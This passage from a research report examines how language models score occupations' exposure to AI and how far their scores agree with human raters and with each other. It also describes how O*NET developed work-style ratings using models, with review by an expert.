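The last column shows that prompt wording matters even when the rater stays the same. GPT-4 gave 24% of tasks a different label when the researchers changed the prompt slightly. On ζ, GPT-4's labels from the two prompts disagreed about as often as GPT-4 and the people did. The researchers say that the order, examples, definitions and level of detail in the prompt can affect the labels.

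These figures probably overstate GPT-4's agreement with human labels a little, because the researchers had already tuned its prompt to match such labels. They treated the human labels as their main results but did not regard either the human or the GPT-4 labels as the truth. Even high agreement would not show that the human labelers or GPT-4 could judge an unfamiliar job.

The rubric is about time saved, but the researchers noticed three kinds of task that, for other reasons, tended to be hard for people and the model to score. In meetings and negotiations, several people would have to change their habits before AI could save time. In counselling and some decisions, rules or custom call for human judgement. For tasks such as making reservations, older software already does the job, so it is unclear what a language model adds.

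GPT-4 also used E2 more often than the human raters did. It labelled every task exposed in 86 occupations, compared with 15 for the human raters. On average across occupations, ζ was 0.55 with GPT-4's labels and 0.46 with the human ones. A study using only GPT-4's labels would therefore report more exposure, though the two sets of labels rank occupations similarly.

### Changing the question

Later studies still give a model a task and a rubric, but have changed nearly everything else about the prompt. The simplest change is to the threshold. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) counts a task as exposed if AI saves a competent worker at least 25% of the time, because even modest savings may matter to people with heavy workloads. If AI cut a four-hour payroll to two and a half hours, saving 37.5% of the time, payroll would be exposed under this rule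 but not under the 50% rule.

The AI that raters imagine also has to change. The 2023 rubric describes a model with a short memory for text and no web access. Mouchel and colleagues' rubric describes a 2026 system that plans, browses the web and works in ordinary office software through the worker's own account, but has no custom link to a company's internal systems. Some tasks that needed added software in 2023 now count as directly exposed. For instance, the AI may be able to use a payroll program that a clerk can open in a browser. Comparing 2023 and 2026 scores without accounting for the new definition would confuse improvements in AI with a broader definition of AI.

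Colombo and colleagues widened the definition in another direction by asking models to rate, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), how well a combination of language models, image processing and robots could perform each task. This includes physical work that the rubric in *GPTs are GPTs* puts under E0. The rating covers performance but not time taken, so a task can score 4 even if using the AI would take longer than doing the work by hand.

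*Digitised workflows* narrows the question to whether an AI agent that can see a screen and control a mouse and keyboard could do the whole task alone. The model gives each task five scores from 0 to 5 instead of one label. They rate how digital the task is, how much of it the agent could do on screen, how little judgement it needs, how well it divides into steps, and how little it depends on the physical world. The average of the four scores other than judgement is 4.46 for bookkeeping clerks, which ranks them 14th of 923 occupations.

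Three of the five scores are nearly interchangeable, which makes it harder to tell why a task is exposed. Across occupations, the scores for digital work, on-screen execution and freedom from the physical world correlate at 0.97 or more. Some of this overlap is real, since work done on a screen seldom involves lifting things. The model may also be repeating one overall rating across the three scores, as O*NET's human respondents seem to have done with the questions about thinking and reasoning.

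### Changing the form of the answer

A single label doesn't show how close the decision was, so Henseke and colleagues asked for probabilities for the four labels, adding up to 1. This mattered particularly because their survey covers 44 broad activities, such as problem solving, and AI may suit only some parts of an activity. They gave E1 full credit and E2 and E3 half credit, as in β.

Suppose a model gives an activity a 45% chance of E0, 15% of E1 and 40% of E2. If the prompt allows only one label, the model would choose E0 and the activity would score 0. Using the probabilities instead gives a score of 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.35. This score reflects the 55% chance that the activity is E1 or E2, although these percentages are only the model's judgement.

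Prompts also differ in whether the model must explain itself. The prompt in *Digitised workflows* forbids explanation, which keeps replies short and cheap. Colombo and colleagues asked for a written reason with every score, and the reasons can expose mistakes that the scores alone would not. One task for administrative services managers is to direct or coordinate a department that provides support services. Mistral 7B, one of their models, scored it 4 and explained that robots could automate data entry, document scanning and mail sorting. The department's staff do those jobs, so the model had largely rated their work instead of the manager's.

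Mouchel and colleagues also prescribe the model's reasoning. The model must split each task into two to five smaller steps, decide how AI affects each one, and base the label on the step that takes the most time. For payroll, the steps might be collecting hours, calculating pay and chasing missing timesheets. If chasing timesheets takes 60% of the time and AI cannot help with it, AI can save at most 40%, so the task correctly fails the 50% test. The rule is less reliable if the longest step takes only 40% of the time. Even if AI cannot help with that step, it could save up to 60% of the total time by speeding up the others, but a label based only on the longest step would be "unexposed".

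### Supplying what the model may not know

A task statement alone doesn't specify the setting. Henseke and colleagues therefore gave the model a short description of the occupational group as well, because selling or solving problems means different things in a software firm and in a skilled trade. They rated each of the 44 activities separately for 25 groups, or 1,100 combinations in total.

Mouchel and colleagues gave the model facts about both the job and AI. For the job, they used six O*NET work context ratings, including how often people in the occupation talk face to face and how much exactness matters. These ratings describe the whole occupation, so the researchers instructed the model not to let them override the task itself. For AI, a program searched about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts and gave the model up to five relevant passages for each task, or none if it found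 nothing relevant.

The passages can give a model information about AI systems newer than its training text, but they also introduce bias. News reports may be promotional, and journalists cover some occupations more than others. In Mouchel and colleagues' tests, the added context mainly changed the overall level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. The context may therefore matter more for counting exposed workers than for comparing occupations.

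### Repeating the question

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, because they usually choose their words with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Researchers keep it low and often run the same prompt several times. *Digitised workflows* used the most common score from three runs. Henseke and colleagues averaged five runs for two of their nine models and ran the other seven once.

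Repeating a run helps with this randomness but little else. Henseke and colleagues found that running the same model again barely changed the ranking of tasks, but switching models could change it considerably. However, they also report that Skills England, a government agency, got significantly different scores from repeated runs of the same prompts while building a national classification of skills, and had to revise its procedure.

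Colombo and colleagues combined scores from different models instead of from repeated runs. Three small open models scored each task, and the task received the most common score. For teaching procedures to staff, the scores were 2, 3 and 2, so the task got a 2. If all three scores differed, the task received the lowest. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 would therefore give 2, where an average would give 3. The researchers chose this rule to be cautious, but it lowers exposure scores for the tasks on which the models disagree most.

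Some studies rerun the same prompt to check that scores are stable, but fewer test whether scores hold when the prompt is reworded. *Digitised workflows* replaced words in its prompt with synonyms, moved the instructions to a different part of the message and rescored 100 tasks. The old and new scores correlated at 0.88 for how digital a task is and 0.91 for how free it is from the physical world, but at only 0.58 for how much judgement it needs, so the judgement scores depended a good deal on how the prompt was written.

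## Do automated scores agree with people and with each other?

Automated scores depend on the language model that produces them, and most studies use only one, so readers cannot tell whether another model or a person would have scored the tasks differently. Several groups have now made that comparison. The ranking of occupations usually stays fairly similar when the rater changes, but the number of exposed workers does not.

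### Agreement by chance

Suppose two raters each pick 10% of tasks at random and call them exposed. They both choose "exposed" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of tasks and "not exposed" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so they agree on 82% of tasks by chance.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

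Here κ is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0, and perfect agreement would give 1. For the human and GPT-4 labels in *GPTs are GPTs*, the formula gives a κ of about 0.23 on α, which counts only direct exposure to a chatbot, and 0.64 on ζ, which also counts exposure through added software. Raw agreement was almost the same for both, at 81% and 82%.

Kappa can be low even when two raters rank tasks identically, because one may be stricter than the other about what counts as exposed. If one rater calls 14% of tasks exposed and the other calls 51% exposed, with identical rankings, they agree on the 14% that both call exposed and the 49% that neither does, or 63% in all. They would agree on about 49% by chance, so kappa is only 0.27. A researcher therefore also needs a rank correlation, which compares the order of the tasks regardless of each rater's threshold.

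### One rubric, three newer models

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico had three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, score the same O*NET tasks with the standard rubric from *GPTs are GPTs*. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which summarises the replication, the models agreed on 57% to 73% of task labels.

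Those percentages include agreement that would occur by chance. If the models had each used the labels in the proportions GPT-4 did in 2023 (about 45% unexposed, 14% directly exposed and 41% exposed through software or images), they would have agreed 39% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.29 and 0.56. This is only a rough guide, since the new models clearly did not use the labels in the same proportions.

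Small differences in average score can produce large differences in the share of occupations above a cut-off. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study from Yin's employer, Northwestern University, reports that one model put 3% of occupations in the high-exposure group and another put 51%. Accountants scored high with Claude 4.5 and much lower with Gemini 2.5, and the models also disagreed about advertising managers and chief executives. Yin adds that the models' rankings barely correlate.

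The choice of model changed the findings about jobs. Yin and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how employment changed over time in more exposed and less exposed groups. The estimated effect on individuals was 2.4 times as large with one model's scores as with another's. Across counties, the estimate was negative and statistically significant with one set of scores, and positive but not significant with another. The county evidence for job losses therefore depended on the model, and the positive estimate is too uncertain to show that AI added jobs.

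*What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, by contrast, found that models largely agreed. Its rubric covers how feasible it is for an AI system to learn a task by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a reward for success. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 scored the same O*NET tasks, and their scores correlated at about 0.97 for occupations and between 0.87 and 0.90 for single tasks. One model still scored tasks higher, with a mean of 33.1 against about 29 for the other two.

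The rubric probably explains much of the contrast. The standard rubric asks for a single label and makes the rater separate tasks a chatbot can speed up from tasks that need software built around it. GPT-4 and people agreed least on this distinction in 2023. A slight change of opinion moves a task from no credit to half credit or from half to full. Henseke and colleagues found the same weakness when one model rated tasks using both their own prompt, which asks for probabilities, and the original single-label rubric. The two sets of ratings agreed at only 0.57, less than the ratings of any two of the nine models in their study.

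### Error that follows the kind of work

Economists have a standard result for scores that contain random error. Let the measured score be x = w + e, where w is true exposure and e is an error unrelated to w or to anything else that affects jobs. The estimated effect of exposure then shrinks by the factor

λ = var(w) / (var(w) + var(e))

which is the reliability of the score. With a reliability of 0.75, a true effect of −4% would show up as about −3%. In a large sample this kind of error hides effects but does not reverse them.

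A second noisy score can correct the bias caused by measurement error. *OLS Estimation when Two Noisy Measures of a Regressor are Available* (Snell, 2025) starts from the well-known result that two such measures can yield a consistent estimate. The usual method divides the covariance between the outcome and one score by the covariance between the two scores, and unrelated errors drop out of both. But if two language models overrate the same tasks, their shared error stays in the denominator and keeps the estimate too small.

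Yin and colleagues call the error in exposure scores non-classical, meaning that it does not behave like random noise. In an invented example, raters A and B agree that roofers are the least exposed of three occupations but disagree about nurses and accountants.

| Occupation | Job growth | Rater A | Rater A plus 0.1 | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | +1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Nurses | +4% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
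| Accountants | −2% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Change in growth per 0.1 of exposure | | −0.58 points | −0.58 points | +0.35 points |

Adding 0.1 to every score does not change the result, because the differences between occupations stay the same. Rater B's scores reverse the result. Surveying more roofers, nurses and accountants would not help, because each new worker would get the same mistaken score as the others in their occupation.

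Scoring errors are more dangerous when they correlate with something else that changed at the same time. For example, much desk work moved to people's homes during the pandemic. If a model overrates work that people can do from home, its scores will correlate with any effect remote work had on hiring, and a researcher may attribute that effect to AI.

### Nine raters and British jobs

Henseke and colleagues examined how much this problem affects actual estimates. They had nine models (three versions of Gemini, five of GPT and one of GLM) rate work activities, then weighted each rating by how important British workers said the activity was in their own jobs.

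The models ranked jobs in a similar order, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 and a median of 0.81. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, while mean exposure varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. Similarly, when the researchers changed the rubric to require AI to save half the time on a task instead of a quarter, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the order of jobs hardly changed. They therefore used each job's rank instead of its raw score in the rest of their analysis.

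They also varied one feature of the rating process at a time, to find out which ones disturb the ranking.

| What differs between two ratings | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.962 |
| Random seed (GPT-4o) | 0.891 |
| Prompt wording (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Vendor | 0.756 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

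Running the same model several times is the easiest safeguard, but it addresses only the smallest source of disagreement. Scores from different versions of Google's models varied as much as scores from different companies' models, so a panel of each company's latest model would understate how much the choice of model affects the scores.

Averaging across models raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for the average of nine. About a quarter of the variance in the ratings came from the raters. Of that quarter, 72% was specific to how one model rated one activity, 17% reflected a model version's general style, and 11% reflected a vendor's. Differences specific to one model and one activity largely cancel out in the average.

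An average score still hides the disagreement from anyone who uses it. Henseke and colleagues therefore ran each analysis nine times, once with each model's scores, and reported all nine results. They then combined them with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for missing data:

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

W is the average sampling variance of the separate estimates, B is the variance between them, m is the number of raters and T is the total variance. The margin of error widens unless the raters all lead to the same estimate, in which case B is zero.

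The choice of rater made little difference to the pay estimates. After 2022, hourly pay in more exposed occupations fell by about 2% relative to occupations one interquartile range lower in exposure, and all nine estimates lay between −1.8% and −2.2%. Disagreement between raters accounted for about a twentieth of the total variance. The pay gap had been narrowing since before ChatGPT, however, so the researchers do not attribute the relative fall to AI.

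New job adverts, by contrast, fell by about 13% after 2022 across the same gap in exposure, and the estimates for all nine raters were negative. Exposure correlates at 0.82 with how many people in an occupation work from home, so the researchers then allowed adverts for remote-friendly occupations to follow their own path over time. After this adjustment, the estimates were positive and significant for seven raters and small and negative for two. The pooled estimate was +0.094 on a logarithmic scale, or about 10% more adverts, with a standard error of 0.069.

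Disagreement between raters made up 98% of that last variance. Without it, the standard error would have been about 0.01, and the estimate would have looked highly statistically significant. A researcher using one of the seven models could have confidently reported that AI exposure increased hiring, while another using GPT-4o could have reported that it made no difference.

Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that the formula has limits. They chose the nine models deliberately instead of drawing them at random from all possible raters, so the wider interval summarizes only these nine and may not hold for other models.

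### Who counts as exposed

In their replication, Yin and colleagues kept the rubric fixed and changed the model. Mouchel and colleagues also varied the choices that come after the rating. They had seven open models from six developers rate 18,796 O*NET tasks, with and without added context about the job and about current AI. They then counted the US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5, and repeated the count, giving different amounts of credit to tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software or image processing.

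| Credit for exposure that needs software or images | GPT-4's 2023 scores | Seven models with context | Seven models with context, weighted to fit Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in the software-or-images category, while the seven models given context put only 12% to 24% there. But six of the seven labelled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. Whether exposure appears to have risen or fallen since 2023 therefore depends on how much credit software-or-images tasks get. Context mattered about as much as the choice of credit. At half credit, the seven models counted 69 million exposed workers without context and 39 million with it.

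The last column shows that how to combine the models is a further choice. Instead of taking a plain average, the researchers weighted the models to best fit records of which tasks people bring to Anthropic's Claude. Most tasks had no recorded use, so the fit favoured Qwen3, the model that gave the lowest scores. Qwen3 received 51% of the weight, and two of the seven models received none.

At half credit, the weighted scores and GPT-4's had a rank correlation of 0.92 across occupations, but some occupations' scores changed a lot. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. A program that retrained workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 would have included court reporters under the old scores but not the new ones. With credit for direct exposure only, the rank correlation was just 0.54, which again suggests that raters disagree most about what a chatbot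 can do unaided.

Average exposure also fell more for low-paid workers. In the lowest-paid fifth, it fell by about half, from 0.177 with GPT-4's scores to 0.086 with the weighted ones. In the highest-paid fifth, it fell by about a sixth, from 0.498 to 0.418. Mouchel and colleagues warn that Claude's users do mostly knowledge work, so fitting the scores to their behaviour biases the scores against work those users don't do. They recommend the unweighted average for describing what AI can do.

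### How the published indices compare

Researchers usually choose between published indices, which differ in their definitions and data as well as their models. Steele and Cruz compared seven, including their own. Two use records of what people ask chatbots to do, and the others include the scores in *GPTs are GPTs*, the index by Felten and colleagues and Webb's patent measure. Despite these differences, the ones published since 2020 tend to rate higher-paid and more complex jobs as more exposed.

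Some of these indices are partly based on others. Anthropic's usage measure gives a task a score of zero if *GPTs are GPTs* rated it below 0.5, however often people use Claude for it. An average that includes both therefore counts some of the 2023 ratings twice.

Indices agree most when they cover the same kind of technology. The British nine-model index correlates at 0.75 to 0.80 with other measures of generative AI, at 0.21 with Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock's 2018 machine-learning rubric, and at −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's estimates of automation. According to the research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), older measures pointed to routine and lower-paid work, while recent ones point to analytical, administrative and managerial work. The negative correlation therefore need not mean that either index is wrong.

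Quite different methods can produce similar results. Schaal asked models about properties of tasks that should in principle make them easy to automate, such as plentiful training data and little reliance on unwritten know-how. The resulting index correlates at 0.72 with the scores in *GPTs are GPTs*. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) used fourteen models to rate Chinese job advertisements, and its scores correlate at 0.73 to 0.77 with the same American scores and at 0.79 with the index by Felten and colleagues. A single model's exposure ratings had a reliability of 0.81, on a measure that also falls when some models rate consistently higher than others. Reliability was only 0.57 for the vaguer question of how far the work complements AI.

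Results in *GPTs are GPTs* seem to conflict with this, because the index by Felten and colleagues was mostly unrelated to the paper's new scores. But that comparison came from a regression that held several other measures fixed, including how routine the work is and how well it suits software. Two indices can be correlated across occupations and still show little relationship after controlling for a third measure that accounts for what they share.

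What the scores have in common may have little to do with AI. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that the index by Felten and colleagues and the scores in *GPTs are GPTs* largely capture how much thinking a job involves, while Webb's patent measure does not. Rai advises anyone who uses the first two to control for cognitive content. If the argument is right, a correlation of 0.79 between two indices may mean only that both separate desk jobs from other jobs. A high correlation with the 2023 scores is also weak evidence about current systems, because those scores describe what was feasible for a language model in early 2023, as *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out.

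### What all the models may get wrong

Henseke and colleagues break each rating into four parts:

rating = true exposure + shared error + the model's own bias + one-off error

Averaging over runs reduces one-off error, and averaging over models reduces their individual biases. Neither removes the error that the models share, just as averaging over a panel of people does not remove the error its members share. Comparing models cannot reveal this shared error, which raises measured reliability because the models agree on it.

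A calculation from the reported figures shows how much shared error could matter. Nobody knows how much of the variance on which the nine models agree is shared error, unrelated to true exposure, but suppose it is a third. If the total variance of one rating is 1, true exposure then contributes 0.50, shared error 0.25 and everything else 0.25. Averaging the nine models cuts the last part to about 0.03. The average has a reliability of 0.75 / 0.78 = 0.96, as reported, but true exposure makes up only 0.50 / 0.78, or 64%, of its variance.

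Automated scores may share errors partly because AI models are rating what AI can do. Yin and colleagues call the approach "circular" because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* likewise lists a chatbot's ability to assess its own capabilities among the assumptions behind the scores. A model has no direct record of how well it would prepare a payroll, so it predicts a plausible answer from its training text, which may exaggerate what AI can do.

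Newer and more capable models don't give steadily higher scores, as they presumably would if models were simply biased towards AI. In the British study, mean exposure fell across three generations of Gemini, from 0.40 to 0.38 to 0.29, and rose and then fell in OpenAI's models. Models also aren't always rating their own abilities. The seven that Mouchel and colleagues used are fairly small, and their rubric was about a much stronger system, which the researchers think may have made the ratings too cautious. These findings are evidence against a steady bias towards AI, but not against an error that all the models share about, say, accountants.

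The research itself may also contribute to the agreement. The 2023 exposure scores, and years of articles about which jobs AI threatens, are public and have probably entered the training text of later models. A model prompted to rate a task may in effect repeat the published answer. Schaal's correlation of 0.72 under a completely different prompt could therefore mean that the method is robust, or that the model had learned the conventional view in training.

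Henseke and colleagues looked for signs that models agree merely because they share a machine's way of reading tasks. Their index correlates about equally well with the human labels from 2023 (0.758) and with GPT-4's (0.753), which they would not expect if that were the reason. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because *GPTs are GPTs* had adjusted GPT-4's prompt to match human labels, and people can hold the same conventional view as the models.

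They also tested whether later models shifted their ratings towards tasks that people had already brought to a chatbot. Five of six comparisons between model generations showed no significant shift, but ratings did move towards those tasks between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The later model may have learned from reports of how people use AI, or it may have judged the tasks better. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

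### People as a check on the models

Researchers have proposed different remedies for this disagreement. Yin, in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), wants researchers to publish a range across methods instead of one figure, and governments to stop basing training priorities on a single model. Mouchel and colleagues want every index to come with its results under the alternative choices. Chawla, Singh and colleagues, in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, report the uncertainty for each task. They had six models rate the benefits and risks of using AI for 609 tasks in computer occupations, and they show the standard deviation across models as an error bar. Six human experts then checked a subset and largely agreed.

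None of these ranges accounts for errors the models share, and detecting those requires evidence from outside the models. Having people rate every task would give up the main advantage of automated scoring, so some researchers have people rate only a selection. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026), four open models scored all 2,087 detailed work activities for how well AI could perform them, from 0 to 3, and for risk, meaning how much harm a failure could do, from 1 to 5. Gao and Huang then picked 100 activities according to how much the four risk scores varied, and 31 experts rated them without seeing the models' answers.

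| How the four models' risk scores compared | Activities | Models' mean | Technology experts' mean | Risk and management experts' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 49 | 3.80 | 3.62 | 3.65 |
| One differed by a point | 17 | 3.31 | 3.30 | 3.45 |
| Evenly split or further apart | 34 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 2.86 |

The experts' and models' capability scores had a rank correlation of 0.876. For risk scores, the correlation with the models was only 0.57 for the technology experts and 0.53 for the risk and management experts. Where the models disagreed most, the risk and management experts gave scores 0.35 points higher than the models did. Gao and Huang interpret this gap as caution among people who would be held responsible for a failure. They did not adjust the models' scores, because their formula already lowers the automation score of risky activities and they did not want to penalise the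 same risk twice.

The result supports using models to rate capability more than using them to rate risk, but it has two weaknesses as a test of capability. The researchers briefed the risk and management experts on current AI beforehand, which may have brought their answers closer to the models'. The experts also rated general activities, many of which they had presumably never done for a living. A close match could therefore partly reflect an impression of AI that the experts and models share, which is the error the check was supposed to find. O*NET has since compared models with experts on its own scales, where the raters have more to base their ratings on.

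Including the 49 activities on which the models agreed was a good decision, because a check limited to disputed cases cannot find a mistake shared by every model. On those 49, the experts' average risk scores were slightly lower than the models', so there was no sign of a large shared error in the average score. Errors in opposite directions on single activities could still cancel out in the averages.

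Mouchel and colleagues also ran human comparisons but don't treat them as evidence because they hand-picked the items. They propose a better test, in which researchers publish their plan in advance, draw contested tasks at random and have people with experience of the occupations label them. The same people could also label a random sample of uncontested tasks at little extra cost. If the models were all wrong about 5% of the tasks on which they agree, a sample of 100 would include at least one such task 99% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994).

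## What happened when O*NET used language models for its own ratings?

In December 2025 O\*NET published language models' ratings of work styles for 891 occupations. O\*NET defines work styles as personality tendencies that can affect how well someone does a job, such as dependability, empathy and tolerance for ambiguity. It had previously rated them by surveying workers and occupation experts. *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings* (Putka, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center and one of its contractors, the Human Resources Research Organization (HumRRO), developed the new method. They wanted ratings that the Center could keep up to date with little or no further surveying.

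### Five specialists set the standard

The Center had recently revised its list to 21 work styles. To compare the models with human ratings, the team chose 125 of O\*NET's 923 occupations, with roughly the same mix of fields and required preparation as the full set. Five professors who study personality at work rated all 21 work styles for each occupation, or 2,625 ratings each. Eight of O\*NET's trained analysts rated the same occupations, both for comparison and as a fallback in case the models did badly.

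The scale ran from −3 (very detrimental to job performance) through 0 (little or no impact) to +3 (very beneficial). Raters judged whether a high level of the trait would help or hurt a person in that occupation. The instructions gave examples, such as humility being somewhat detrimental to selling and empathy being very beneficial to caring for others.

Both groups trained the same way. They rated three occupations and discussed their disagreements, then did the same with 22 more. They rated the remaining 100 alone. The specialists found O\*NET's supplemental tasks distracting, so the team told raters to consider only core tasks wherever O\*NET had identified them.

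The team dropped a specialist's rating if it was two or more points from the average of the other four, unless two or more specialists were that far from the others. This removed one rating from 16% of the 2,625 averages. For the remaining ratings, the reliability of the five-person average was 0.84 across the 21 work styles, and that of a single specialist was about 0.54. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the outliers were removed first.

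Reliability was highest for empathy and intellectual curiosity (0.93) and lowest for dependability (0.57). The specialists considered dependability beneficial or very beneficial in 95% of the occupations, which left little difference between occupations for them to agree on. The average of the eight analysts' ratings was less reliable (0.78) than the specialists', despite the three extra raters.

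### Comparing 22 methods

The team tried 22 methods to see whether a language model would work best, and calculated how closely each one's ratings correlated with the specialists' across the 125 occupations.

| Methods | What they used | Average correlation with specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nine formulas | Earlier human judgements of which work styles help with O\*NET's work activities and work contexts | 0.38 to 0.56 |
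| One regression | Three existing O\*NET ratings for each work style, weighted to fit the specialists' ratings | 0.71 |
| Four prompts without examples | The occupation's description and tasks, with skills, work context and required preparation in some versions | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| Four prompts with examples | Similar information, plus occupations with low, middling and high ratings | 0.77 |
| Three variants | A shorter scale, step-by-step reasoning, or sample job titles | 0.73 to 0.75 |
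| Final prompt | Example occupations at points all along the scale | 0.82 |

The regression used no language model and did as well as the prompts without examples. But the team fitted it to the same 125 occupations they tested it on, which gave it an advantage.

Giving the model more facts about the occupation made almost no difference, while giving it examples raised the correlation by about 0.07. This suggests that the model already had enough information about the jobs and mainly needed examples of how the specialists applied each work style. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help. The short scale scored 0.74 with it and 0.75 without it.

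Some of the final prompt's lead over the baseline may come from averaging. The team averaged three runs for the final prompt and the three variants. It reports doing the same for the baseline of 0.77, but the baseline's correlations for all 21 work styles are identical to those from an earlier single run.

### The winning prompt

The final prompt tells the model that it is an industrial-organizational psychologist with expertise in personality measurement and job analysis. It then gives the name and definition of one work style, followed by the occupation's title, description, sample job titles and tasks. Like the human raters, the model is given only the core tasks where O\*NET has identified them. For bookkeeping clerks, this leaves out payroll, which is a supplemental task.

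The team prompts the model for a whole number from 5 (very detrimental) to 35 (very beneficial), with a label at every fifth point. They chose this scale because models tend to answer in whole numbers, whereas the average of five specialists' ratings can fall between whole numbers. Dividing the answer by 5 and subtracting 4 converts it to the original scale, so 32 becomes 2.4.

To choose the examples, the team divided the specialists' ratings of each work style into five to seven ranges and took three to five occupations from each. When no occupation had a rating in a range, such as the detrimental end for dependability, the team left the range empty instead of inventing an example.

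The team ran the prompt three times each on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It averaged the runs for each model, then averaged the results across the three models. Rating 21 work styles for 891 occupations took 168,399 answers (21 × 891 × 9).

Averaging raised the reliability of the ratings from 0.82 for one run of one model to 0.98 for the average of nine runs. Putka and colleagues interpret the second figure as the expected correlation with the ratings of another three randomly chosen models. That is probably optimistic, since two of their three models were versions of the same one.

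### How close the models came

Across all 125 occupations, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the specialists'. Some of those occupations were examples in the prompt, so the prompt effectively gave the models part of the answer. Excluding those occupations, the average was 0.80.

The specialists' own ratings also contain random error, which lowers any correlation with them. The usual correction is

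corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the specialists' average)

For dependability across all 125 occupations, this gives 0.66 / √0.57 = 0.87. The correction raises the overall average from 0.84 to 0.91, or from 0.80 to 0.87 without the example occupations. The corrected figures estimate how closely the models would match a very large group of similar specialists, but they don't account for mistakes that the specialists share.

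The table shows results for some of the work styles. The last three columns leave out the example occupations.

| Work style | Models and specialists, all 125 occupations | Models and specialists | The same, corrected | Analysts and specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership orientation | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Empathy | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Perseverance | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
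| Humility | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Dependability | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The models' ratings were closer than the analysts' to the specialists' on 17 of the 21 work styles. The analysts' ratings were closer on humility, dependability, adaptability and self-control. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the models' prompt included examples of the specialists' ratings and the analysts received none.

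The 0.80 is also not fully independent, because the team chose the final prompt by comparing methods on these same 125 occupations. Leaving out the examples doesn't fix this. A stricter test would have set some occupations aside until the prompt was chosen. The models' training text may also have included O\*NET's older work-style ratings, which are public and cover several of the same traits.

### Where the models rated too high or too low

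Before any adjustment, the models' average rating was higher than the specialists' on all 21 work styles. The gap averaged 0.44 points on the seven-point scale and ranged from 0.14 for attention to detail to 0.68 for initiative.

The team corrected this in two steps. It first raised the ratings for each work style to a power chosen to make their distribution resemble the specialists'. It then matched the average and spread:

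final rating = specialists' mean + specialists' SD × (model rating − models' mean) / models' SD

For initiative, the models' ratings had a mean of 1.71 and a standard deviation (SD) of 0.64, while the specialists' ratings had a mean of 1.03 and an SD of 0.65. If we ignore the first step, a model rating of 2.35 is one SD above the models' mean, so it becomes 1.03 + 0.65 = 1.68.

After this calibration, 82% of the models' ratings were within half a point of the specialists'. About 11% were too high and 7% too low by half a point or more. While 1.5% were off by a full point or more, individual ratings for cautiousness and optimism were off by more than two points. These figures cover the occupations that the team used for the calibration, so errors may be larger for other occupations.

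Some of the remaining error varied with the kind of work. In the eight occupations that need little or no preparation, the models' ratings were on average 0.17 points too low, with larger gaps for perseverance (0.40) and dependability (0.37). In the 22 occupations that need the most preparation, they were on average 0.05 points too high. The average error by field ranged from −0.21 in building and grounds cleaning to +0.18 in the sciences. Putka and colleagues advise caution because the groups are small, with only three cleaning occupations and seven in the sciences. If the pattern is real, the models' ratings are slightly too low for the personal qualities that low-paid jobs require.

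### The human review

The Center did not publish the models' ratings directly. Fred Oswald of Rice University, one of the five specialists, reviewed the full set of 18,711. To direct his attention, the team flagged 575 of them for one or more of these reasons:

- The rating differed from the specialists' by at least one point.
- The three models disagreed strongly about where the occupation ranked.
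- The occupation ranked very differently in O\*NET's older ratings of a similar work style.

Oswald changed 249 flagged ratings, or 1.3% of all ratings. Half of the changes were about a tenth of a point or less, though he raised one cautiousness rating by 2.43 points. He left the 18,136 unflagged ratings as they were. They may all have been acceptable, or he may have looked closely only at the flagged ones. An error that all three models shared would have been flagged only if specialists or earlier surveys had given a very different rating.

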